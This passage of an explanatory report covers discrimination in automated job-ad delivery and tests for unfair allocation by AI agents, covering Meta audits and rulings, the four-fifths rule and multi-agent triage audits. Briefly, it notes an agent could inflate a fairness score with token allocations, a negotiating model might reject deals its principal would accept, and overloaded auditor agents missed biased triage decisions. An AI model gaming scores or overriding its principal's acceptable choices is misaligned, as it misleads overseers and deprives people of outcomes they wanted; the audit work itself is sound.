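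The main results from Chaki and colleagues do not establish their claim that debate can produce a joint allocation fairer than either agent would reach alone. The study scores the two agents' final proposals separately, but a hospital can carry out only one, and with a biased partner the proposals remained far apart. The scores also count a need as met if the patient receives any amount of the resource, so an agent could improve its score by giving everyone a token hour of nursing. A more direct check for discrimination would be to submit pairs of patients who differ only in a protected characteristic and compare what each receives.

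## Job adverts that reach fewer women

An employer can aim a job advert equally at men and women and still reach mostly men. Online platforms sell advertising space through automated auctions, so an advert's audience depends partly on what other advertisers will pay. The bidders are specialised programs that calculate what a view or a click is worth, not language-model agents. Unlike the bargaining agents that settled into unequal conventions, these programs can leave one group with less without learning anything about one another.

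### How an auction chooses an audience

When a Facebook user is about to see an advert, the platform holds an auction among all the adverts aimed at that person. Most advertisers set a budget and a goal, such as clicks, and the platform's software bids for them. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Facebook's owner, Meta, uses to rank the adverts:

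total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants. The quality score rates the advert's content. The user sees the advert with the highest total value.

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men are each about to see one advert. An employer bids $1 per click for all of them. A retailer bids $1.50 per click for the 600 women and 200 men most likely to buy its products. Nobody else bids more than $0.50. To keep the example simple, every advert has a predicted click rate of 2% and a quality score of zero. For the 800 people the retailer bids on, its advert scores 3 cents and the employer's scores 2 cents, so they see the retailer's. The employer's advert reaches the other 400 women and 800 men, although the employer bid the same for everyone and the retailer was only trying to sell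 its products.

The employer would still lose those 600 women even if women were keener on the job than men. If the predicted click rate for women were 2.5%, its advert would score only 2.5 cents. The employer would win everyone if it could afford to bid more than $1.50.

The platform's predictions can also make a job advert reach fewer women, even when competition for men and women is the same. Suppose the strongest rival scores 1.5 cents for every user, and the platform predicts that 2% of men but only 1% of women will click on the job advert. The employer's bid of $1 then scores 2 cents for men and 1 cent for women, so only men see the advert.

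### A careers advert in 191 countries

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found evidence of the first cause. In 2016 they worked with a small website to advertise information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They ran the same Facebook advert, aimed at all adults, in 191 countries. It reached over 20% more men than women, and men accounted for 28% more of the total views.

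| Age | Views by men | Views by women | Extra views by men | Men's click rate | Women's click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 15% | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 34% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 45% | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 37% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 19% | 0.15% | 0.21% |
| 65 and over | 192,317 | 153,470 | 25% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

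Women clicked more often than men in every age group, so the platform was not simply responding to a lack of interest among women. Women also used Facebook at least as actively as men. The gap between the numbers of men and women reached did not depend on how a country scored on measures of women's education, employment and equality, which counts against the idea that the software had picked up local prejudice.

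That left competition among advertisers as the explanation. Facebook suggests how much advertisers should bid to have a good chance of winning, and its suggested bids were about 5 cents higher for women than for men, compared with an average bid of 45 cents. Data from a separate online retailer may explain the difference, as women who clicked on its adverts were more likely than men to put something in their basket.

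This explanation is consistent with the website paying almost exactly the same per click for men and women, about 12 cents. Women clicked more often, so at the same price per click, each view by a woman cost over a quarter more. The website had also set the same maximum bid for both sexes, so it would have lost the most expensive auctions.

Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on competition suggestive rather than conclusive, because they could not observe how Facebook's algorithm worked. The age pattern fits the competition explanation only roughly. The suggested bid for women aged 45 to 54 was only about 3 cents higher than for men of the same age, yet men in that group saw the advert 37% more often.

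Men also saw more of the adverts when the researchers ran them on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter, but competition for women's attention may not explain every case. On Instagram, men clicked more often than women. On Twitter, a thousand views cost about $0.59 for women and $0.71 for men, although higher demand for women's attention would be expected to make their views more expensive.

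### The platform's own predictions

Ali, Korolova and colleagues tested both causes on Facebook in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019). To study competition, they ran the same advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the audience at very low budgets and less than 45% at high ones. This fits the example above, in which a higher bid reaches the women previously lost to the retailer.

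To study prediction, the researchers changed the advert but kept the budget, target audience and timing the same. Each advert then faced the same competition, so any difference in who saw it had to come from how the platform responded to its content. The audience was over 75% male for a bodybuilding advert and over 90% female for a cosmetics advert. The image affected who saw an advert more than the rest of its content did.

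Users' reactions could still have caused this, if men clicked on the bodybuilding advert and the software then showed it to more men. Ali and colleagues therefore made the images 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the picture. When the adverts were open to all American users, the hidden images stereotypically associated with men reached an audience that was 58% male, compared with 44% for those associated with women. Facebook was apparently classifying images automatically and choosing an audience before anyone had reacted.

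They then advertised 11 types of job, using five images for each. Adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the one for taxi jobs was 75% Black.

Together, the two methods can separate the causes in other cases. If the people an employer's advert reaches change when only the budget changes, competition is affecting who sees it. If two adverts with the same budget, target audience and timing reach different people, the platform's predictions cause the difference. Neither test shows whether the predictions are accurate. Even if more men than women want to see adverts for lumber jobs, a woman who wants such a job is less likely to hear about it.

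### Newer audits

Both studies describe Facebook as it was several years ago. In 2021 researchers at the University of Southern California audited adverts for jobs with similar qualifications. According to The Intercept (2021), they found that an advert for Domino's delivery drivers reached a higher share of men than one for delivery work with Instacart, a grocery service. The difference matched the existing gender imbalance between the two workforces. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021) called this illegal under American employment law, but an audit can only show who saw the adverts, and a court would have to decide whether anyone was liable.

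In a more recent audit, *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a state agency that was advertising support for small businesses rather than jobs. The agency wanted its Google Search adverts to reach men and women equally. Two campaigns ran for 31 weeks in 2024, identical except for the goal set for Google's software. When the goal was to maximise clicks, men accounted for 55% of the views by people whose gender Google had inferred. When the goal was to maximise useful visits to the agency's website, men's share was about 49%, with no consistent lean either way. An advertiser's choice of goal may therefore affect who sees an advert, even if the goal has nothing to do with gender.

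The agency then split its budget equally between men and women. Men still accounted for 52% of the views in the click campaign, because views by women cost about 10% more. A cheaper version also included people whose gender Google could not infer. It left the men's share in the click campaign at 54.7%, hardly different from before the split, although Corpus and Koenecke present it as a useful compromise.

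### Treatment, impact and indirect discrimination

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits disparate treatment in employment, and the Fair Housing Act prohibits it in housing. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race. An employer that told Facebook not to show a job advert to women would be doing this.

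Both laws also cover disparate impact, in which a neutral practice burdens a protected group more than others without adequate justification, even if nobody intended the result. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. A worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. Courts and regulators use statistical tests and rules of thumb, such as the four-fifths rule, to judge whether a gap is large enough to matter.

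European law has a similar concept called indirect discrimination. An apparently neutral practice is unlawful if it puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Once a complainant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to disprove it.

If a platform skews an advert's audience by using sex to predict who will click, a court could see that as disparate treatment. If the skew arises because a retailer outbids an employer for women's attention, it looks more like disparate impact, since the auction applies the same rule to everyone.

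### The settlement with Meta

The US Justice Department sued Meta over housing adverts on June 21, 2022, and settled within a week, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2023). The department alleged that Meta's algorithms discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics when choosing who saw the adverts. Meta paid $115,054, which the department describes as the maximum penalty at the time. It also stopped using a tool that found audiences for housing adverts, and it built a new program called the Variance Reduction System.

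The system compares two audiences. One consists of the people eligible to see an advert, weighted by how many adverts of any kind they have recently seen. The other is the advert's actual audience. The gap between them is

variance = ½ · Σ |eligible share − actual share|,

added up over the groups. In the example with the retailer, women are half of the eligible audience but a third of the actual one, so the variance is ½ · (1/6 + 1/6), or about 17%. The settlement required a gender variance of at most 10% for 91.7% of housing adverts with 1,000 or more views. For estimated race, the target was 81% of adverts.

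When the gap is too large, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users. Multiplying the employer's bid by 1.6 for women would raise its score from 2 cents to 3.2 cents, enough to beat the retailer. But the advertiser pays for the higher bids, so a fixed budget reaches fewer people.

Imana and colleagues tested the system from the outside by running 36 pairs of identical adverts. They labelled one advert in each pair as housing, which turned the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. Gender gaps were mostly small to begin with. With the system on, the average cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12%, and the number of people reached fell by 10%.

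The targets also have gaps. They measure views, so an advert that 100 men each saw once and one woman saw 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. They also treat small and large campaigns alike. In a sample of political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views, so Meta could in theory meet the race target while leaving most views uncorrected, though Imana and colleagues do not show that it did.

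Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, but it may have little effect on them. The researchers ran an advert for a hair product under different labels. Black users made up 43–44% of its audience under the housing label, 55–60% under the employment and credit labels, and 60–65% with no label. The test used one advert and compared audiences by race, so its results do not show how the system affects women's access to job adverts.

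Splitting a budget between demographic groups reached more people than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. Employers cannot easily do this themselves, but Meta could do it for them. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to correct the imbalance by running separate adverts for men and women, Facebook rejected the adverts because its anti-discrimination rules did not let job advertisers exclude either sex.

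Court oversight of the settlement was due to run through June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department. Corpus and Koenecke described the system as still in use that year. Once oversight ends, Meta can choose whether to use the system for housing adverts, as it always could for job adverts.

### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

European equality bodies have dealt with job adverts directly. The campaign group Global Witness paid to run real vacancies from the job site Indeed on Facebook, with neutral pictures and wording. A lawyer for the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann described the method in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. In Global Witness's British tests, women made up 95% of the people shown an advert for nursery nurses, and men made up 75% of those shown one for pilots.

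On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender when showing job adverts to Dutch users, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. The Institute treated showing job adverts as a service that Meta itself provides, according to the Dutch law firm Prakken d'Oliveira. Global Witness's research was enough to create a presumption of discrimination. Meta then had to show that its algorithm did not discriminate but failed, according to a CNN report carried by the American television station KVIA.

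France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025. It found that the system treated Facebook users differently because of their gender, which amounted to indirect discrimination, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). It recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it had done, according to a copy of the story on LexisNexis. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its options.

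These are the clearest official findings that the delivery of Facebook's job adverts was unlawful. But neither body is a court, and neither can force Meta to change its system.

### Federal enforcement since April 2025

In the United States, federal enforcement has moved in the opposite direction. An executive order of April 23, 2025, directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to review existing court orders based on disparate impact. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints under Title VII, told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact.

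The order did not change the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it too. Workers whose complaints the Commission closes can still sue, as can people who believe they have suffered housing discrimination. But they must pay for their own experts and may never learn which adverts they did not see. In the Meta case, the government had the resources to investigate a pattern that no individual user could observe.

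States can also act under their own laws. California's employment regulations have covered software that directs job adverts to particular groups since October 2025. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in recruitment in a way that has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. Individuals can also sue platforms under state law. In *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023), a California appeals court revived a lawsuit by a woman who said Facebook had withheld insurance adverts from women and older people.

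### Who could be liable

The retailer in the example is the least likely to be liable. It did not advertise a job, and wanting to sell to women is lawful. Its bids affected who heard about the job, but it had no reason to know that the employer was bidding for the same people.

The employer did not intend to exclude women either, so disparate treatment would be hard to prove. A disparate-impact claim is more plausible if the employer recruited only through adverts it knew reached few women, especially if a larger budget, a different goal or another way of advertising would have reached more. Lambrecht and Tucker noted in 2019 that the law was unsettled on how these rules apply to targeted advertising.

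The platform has the most control, since it makes the predictions, sets the auction's rules and can see who is missing from the audience. But Title VII mainly covers employers, employment agencies and unions, and a platform can argue it is none of these. The platform can also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for other people's content. Ali and colleagues argued that this defence is weaker when the platform chooses the audience, and the California court refused to dismiss the insurance lawsuit under Section 230. The Fair Housing Act is less restrictive about who can be liable, and the Dutch ruling avoided the problem by treating the delivery of job adverts as Meta's own service.

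The cause would be hardest to prove where competition alone produced the gap. Lambrecht and Tucker point out that an inspector reading the code would probably have found only a program designed to keep advertisers' costs down. To find the cause, an investigator would also need the rival bids, which the platform has but employers and job seekers do not.

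## Tests for discriminatory and wasteful allocation

A job advert can reach unequal numbers of men and women even when the advertiser bids the same amount for both, so tests for discrimination usually start by measuring how much each group received. Further tests check for the cause of any difference and for a better allocation. Most of these tests are screens, like the tests for collusion.

### The four-fifths rule

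The best-known outcome test comes from hiring guidelines that American federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted in 1978. The test compares groups' selection rates, meaning the share of each group's applicants who get the job. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. A ratio below four-fifths (0.8) suggests adverse impact, the agencies' term for a disparate impact that the employer may have to justify.

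In an example from the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, an employer hires 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.5, which is below the four-fifths threshold. The agencies call this threshold a rule of thumb that helps them decide which employers to question, not a legal definition.

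The ratio of selection rates can be close to 1 despite a serious disparity when most people are selected. Suppose an employer's policy of rejecting anyone with an arrest record excludes 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, even though Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. The agencies would treat this as adverse impact if there were enough data to rule out chance.

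The EEOC now plans to withdraw the guidelines. Its regulatory agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Withdrawal would not change Title VII or stop other agencies from using the guidelines.

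### When the gap could be chance

The EEOC uses an example to show why a low ratio in a small sample is weak evidence. An employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%), so the ratio is 0.75, which is below the threshold. If one job had gone to a Black applicant instead of a white one, the Black selection rate would have been higher than the white rate.

A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap this large if both groups had the same prospects. A common version calculates

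z = (p_1 − p_2) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_1 + 1/n_2)],

where p_1 and p_2 are the two selection rates, n_1 and n_2 are the numbers of applicants and p is the selection rate for everyone together. If z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, chance would produce such a gap less than 5% of the time. Here z is only 0.5. With 8,000 white and 2,000 Black applicants and the same rates, the ratio would still be 0.75 but z would be 5.1, which is strong evidence of a real difference.

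The significance test has the opposite weakness and can miss a large disparity in a small sample. If an employer hires six of ten men and three of ten women, the impact ratio is 0.5 but z is only 1.3. The agencies therefore rely mainly on the ratio and add a significance test when there are many selections. An investigator testing an AI agent can solve this problem more easily by running the agent on more cases.

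### Comparing like with like

A disparity that is too large to be due to chance may still have a legitimate cause. *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, a commentary on the guidelines, describes a 1987 case in which an American appeals court distinguished between unlawful discrimination, legitimate causes and chance. To check for a legitimate cause, an investigator can compare people who applied for the same job or are alike in some other relevant way. The table shows two invented employers that each fill two types of role.

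| Employer and role | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First employer, role A | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 1.00 |
| First employer, role B | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 1.00 |
| First employer, total | 52 of 100 | 28 of 100 | 0.54 |
| Second employer, role A | 15 of 20 (75%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 0.53 |
| Second employer, role B | 20 of 80 (25%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 0.60 |
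| Second employer, total | 35 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 1.00 |

At the first employer, controlling for role removes the disparity. Women did worse overall because most of them applied for the role that was harder to get. At the second employer, the totals are equal even though there is a disparity in both roles.

Controlling for a factor can also hide discrimination. Suppose the first employer used one agent to assign applicants to roles, rather than letting them choose, and a second agent to decide whom to hire. If the first agent sent most women to role B, comparing men and women within each role would test only the second agent and miss the first agent's effect. Role is a fair control only if the system under investigation did not determine it.

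### Changing one attribute at a time

A paired-case test gives an agent two cases that are identical except for one protected attribute, such as sex or race. The investigator does not have to find real people who are alike in every other respect. If the attribute consistently changes the decision, that is evidence of disparate treatment.

This test can miss a neutral rule that burdens one group more than another. An agent that rejects anyone with a two-year gap in employment will treat both members of a pair alike, but it may still reject more women than men. An investigator therefore also needs to compare selection rates across groups.

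Language models can also give different answers to the same input. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) measured this noise by submitting identical cases repeatedly. They wrote artificial profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage decisions, each in six versions that differed only in the name. The names were associated with white, Black and Hispanic men and women. Three Claude models and a small Llama model made 7,909 decisions.

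Their first analysis compared the spread across the six names with the difference between two runs of the same case. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as a sign of substantial disparity. But the gap between the highest and lowest of six random numbers is, on average, larger than the gap between two. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average gap is 2.53σ for six numbers and 1.13σ for two, which is 2.25 times as large. Almost all of the apparent disparity came from comparing a gap across six results with a gap between two.

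The corrected analysis covered 34 combinations of model, type of decision and instructions. In four of them, all in hiring, some names scored consistently higher than others. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was only 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. White men's names scored lowest in all four, the reverse of what studies of this type usually find.

Only one of the 34 combinations fell below the four-fifths threshold. Claude Sonnet advanced 50% of candidates with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.77. Each percentage comes from two runs of 24 profiles, so the counts were 24 and 31 selections. Morla and colleagues consider this result worth checking, not proof of adverse impact in a deployed system.

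Finding no effect elsewhere is not strong evidence of fairness either. In lending and triage, the main test would miss a moderate effect (half the size of the model's own noise) about half the time. Names can also suggest social class or immigration status, so the benchmark does not isolate race. Each decision came from a single model call, even when the model was told to imagine a panel of reviewers, so the results do not show what happens when several agents interact.

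### One triage agent or nine

Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch It?*, tested a group of agents on pairs of patients in a simulated disaster, where patients arrived over time and needed scarce hospital beds. The patients in each pair had the same medical condition and history but differed in nationality, religion, body type or an indirect clue such as their brand of phone. Arslan counted a pair as showing bias if the two patients had different outcomes.

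In one condition, a single agent assessed the patients, allocated the beds and checked its own decisions. In the other, four agents assessed patients, three allocated beds and two audited the allocations. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older model. Arslan also varied whether arrivals were steady or increasing, whether there were five or eight beds, and whether the auditors could review one decision per time step or as many as they needed. Running each of these eight settings 12 times in each condition produced 192 episodes and 2,304 resolved pairs.

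Dividing the work did not clearly change how often pairs had unequal outcomes. The single agent produced unequal outcomes in 79 of 1,152 pairs (6.9%) and the nine agents did so in 70 (6.1%), a difference that could easily be chance.

The difference was in how many decisions were flagged. The single agent flagged fewer than 1% of its own decisions, while the separate auditors flagged between 7% and 62%, depending on which of five policies they were checking. Even so, 30.0% of the nine agents' biased outcomes went unflagged, with the share rising from 18.4% when the auditors had enough capacity to 43.8% when they were overloaded.

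The percentages are consistent with these numbers of biased pairs:

| Auditors | Biased pairs | Reviewed | Caught | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough capacity | 38 | 38 | 31 | 7 |
| Overloaded | 32 | 21 | 18 | 14 |
| Overloaded, riskiest decisions first | 24 | 22 | 19 | 5 |

Auditors judged the cases they reviewed about as well when overloaded as when they had enough capacity. They caught 18 of the 21 biased pairs they reviewed when overloaded, compared with 31 of 38 when they had enough capacity. Overloaded auditors missed 14 biased pairs in total, 11 of which they never reviewed.

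Arslan then reran the overloaded episodes with a queue in which the auditors first reviewed decisions that denied treatment or mentioned a protected attribute in their reasoning. Coverage rose from 65.6% to 91.7%. The undetected share fell from 43.8% to 20.8%, but this drop was not statistically significant because there were so few biased pairs.

Some of the unequal outcomes may not have been discrimination. Arslan attributes every difference in outcome within a pair to the characteristic that differed, but the model's randomness could also have led it to treat two identical patients differently. Testing pairs that matched in every respect, including nationality and religion, would have shown how often this happened. The study also doesn't report a false-alarm rate, the share of fair decisions that the auditors flagged. It provides stronger support for the claim that overloaded auditors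 miss cases than for any estimate of how biased the agents were.

### Envy-free and proportional shares

Some tests of fairness do not involve protected groups. They ask whether each person or agent has reason to object to its share. An allocation is envy-free if nobody would prefer someone else's share to their own. It is proportional if each of n recipients gets at least 1/n of what they think everything is worth. In symbols, where v_i(A_j) is the value that recipient i places on recipient j's share and v_i(M) is the value i places on everything,

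envy-free: v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(A_j) for every i and j

proportional: v_i(A_i) ≥ v_i(M)/n for every i.

Suppose agents for three clinics negotiate over three donated machines. The table shows how much each clinic values each machine. Each clinic's values add up to 12, so a proportional share is worth at least 4.

| Clinic | Scanner | Ventilator | Analyser |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| East | 4 | 4 | 4 |
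| West | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The highest possible total is 16, which requires giving each machine to the clinic that values it most. North gets the scanner and the ventilator, West gets the analyser and East gets nothing. This allocation is neither proportional nor envy-free. If North gets the scanner, East the ventilator and West the analyser, the total is 15 and the allocation meets both standards. If North gets the ventilator, East the analyser and West the scanner, the total is 14. Every clinic then has a proportional share, but North would prefer West's scanner.

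When the value of a share is the sum of its parts, as here, every envy-free allocation is also proportional. But neither standard can always be met. If two clinics want a single machine, one must go without. Both standards also ignore need, which would usually matter more than envy in deciding who gets a hospital bed.

### Whether a model can judge fairness for people

An auditor might ask a language model whether an allocation is fair, but the answer may differ from what people would say. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 150 people who had judged how four pirates divided ten items. Each model was given the same questions as the people, from the point of view of one pirate. The models' answers matched the people's 55% to 67% of the time. Larger models and models with stronger reasoning were not reliably closer to people.

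Both people and models preferred envy-free allocations to proportional ones, but the models were stricter. People accepted shares that met only a weaker standard about half the time, while the most advanced reasoning models almost never did. One such standard allows envy if it would disappear once the other pirate gave up a single item.

The wording of the question also affected judgments of fairness. People judged 73% of shares fair when asked whether their share was acceptable, but only 31% when fairness meant declining to swap with another pirate. Most models also judged fewer shares fair under the second wording, but DeepSeek-R1 judged more of them fair, rising from 25% to 46%.

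When models could see how much everyone valued each share, they took over 80% of the available swaps that left both sides at least as well off, while people took fewer than half. Most models never gave up value to help another player, but a substantial share of people sometimes did.

Han and colleagues warn that a strict model negotiating for someone could reject a deal that the person would have accepted. Their human data come mainly from the United States and Canada, so people elsewhere may accept different deals. When an auditor knows the values, as in the clinic example, they can check for envy and proportionality without asking a model.

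### Measuring waste

An auditor can measure waste by comparing the allocation the agents actually produced with the best feasible one. The price of anarchy is the same comparison for the worst equilibrium.

Suppose the clinics' agents settle on the allocation worth 14, when the highest possible total is 16. If every clinic must receive a proportional share, the best feasible total is 15. The fairness requirement then accounts for one unit of the gap, and the other unit is waste.

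Adding up values assumes that a point means the same to every clinic. A weaker test, which doesn't need this assumption, is whether any trade would make at least one clinic better off and none worse off. In the allocation worth 14, no trade between two clinics does this. North would gain by swapping its ventilator for West's scanner, but West would lose. In a three-way trade, however, North could take the scanner, East the ventilator and West the analyser. North would gain 1 and the others would lose nothing. An auditor who checked only pairs of clinics would miss this trade.

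Finding the allocation with the highest total value gets harder as the number of items and recipients grows. Ten items can go to four recipients in 4¹⁰ ways, or about a million, which a computer can check. Fifty items and twenty recipients have about 10⁶⁵ possible allocations, too many to check one by one. If values simply add up, you can still quickly find an upper limit on the total by giving each item to whoever values it most. An allocation with a total close to that limit can't be very wasteful, but one far below it may fall short only because fairness requires it.

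The benchmark must also use only information that the agents had. A triage system that keeps one bed free for an emergency may look wasteful if no emergency arrives. It should be compared with the best rule that could be followed without knowing who would arrive next.

### Searching for a fairer alternative

When an agent does produce a disparity, the next step is to look for a version that works as well with a smaller one. The 1978 *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* include a section on considering suitable alternatives, and a less discriminatory alternative can decide a disparate-impact case. For an AI agent, the search could go as follows:

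1. Choose a measure of performance and decide how small a loss would be acceptable.
2. Create alternatives by changing the instructions, the information the agent sees, its goal or the cut-off for a decision.
3. Run every version on the same cases and record its performance and impact ratio.
4. Among the versions that perform well enough, choose the one with the smallest disparity.
5. Test that version again on new cases.

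Suppose a hiring agent identifies suitable candidates correctly 82% of the time with an impact ratio of 0.70. Removing postcodes from applications leaves accuracy unchanged and raises the ratio to 0.78. Lowering the cut-off as well reduces accuracy to 81% and raises the ratio to 0.86. If losing one percentage point of accuracy is acceptable, the last version is the best of the three. Setting different cut-offs for men and women might raise the ratio further, but could itself count as disparate treatment.

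The retest is necessary because the best of many versions may have scored well by chance. If an agent's true selection rates are 40% for men and 30% for women, its ratio is 0.75. In a trial with 100 men and 100 women, it would still score 0.8 or more over a third of the time. A search through dozens of such versions would almost certainly find one that seemed to pass.

Some improvements come from changing the system around an agent. Arslan's new audit queue, for example, used the same agents and the same number of reviews. The choice of campaign goal in the Google advertising audit is another example.

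### Testing the whole system

Each agent in a system can pass a test that the system fails. Suppose one agent selects 50% of men and 42% of women for interview, and another hires 50% of the men and 42% of the women it interviews. Each has an impact ratio of 0.84. But together they hire 25% of male applicants and 17.6% of female applicants, a ratio of 0.71.

Under federal guidelines, the EEOC first tests the total selection process for adverse impact, and examines the separate steps if it finds any. The same order makes sense for groups of agents, but an auditor should check the individual agents even when the group passes, because one agent's preference for men may be offsetting another's preference for women.

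Interacting agents can also produce a disparity that none of them shows alone, as in the bargaining model. Morla and colleagues cite a credit-scoring simulation by Madigan and colleagues in which several agents together showed a bias that could not be traced to any of them. Testing each agent separately with paired cases would not reveal such a bias.

A test of the whole system should vary at least four things:

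- **Partners.** An agent may treat people differently when it works with another model, a person or, as in the hospital-bed debates, a biased agent.
- **Group sizes.** A test with equal groups would miss any disadvantage that comes from being a minority.
- **Starting conditions.** Early history can determine which convention forms, as in Axtell and colleagues' simulations.
- **Length of run.** A short run may end before a convention has formed, or mistake a temporary pattern for a lasting one.

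Arslan's experiment tested a whole system. It varied the workload, the beds and the audit capacity, but not the model or the number of agents in each role. Testing every combination of four sets of partners, three group sizes and five starting conditions would take 1,200 runs, with 20 runs for each of the 60 combinations. Testing different run lengths would need no extra runs if the auditor recorded the results at several points during each run.

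The auditor must measure the gap between groups within each run before averaging. Suppose green agents get 6 and blue agents get 4 in half the runs, and the reverse happens in the other half. Both groups average 5 across the runs, even though every run ended unfairly. Averaging the size of the gap gives the correct figure of 2. Chance alone also produces gaps, so the auditor should compare that figure with the gap between groups formed by randomly shuffling the agents' labels.

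If the system fails, the auditor can replace one agent at a time with a version that treats both groups equally. In the hiring example, replacing either agent would raise the overall ratio to 0.84, enough to pass. The test therefore does not show which agent is to blame, and if different companies supplied the agents, each company could blame the other's agent.
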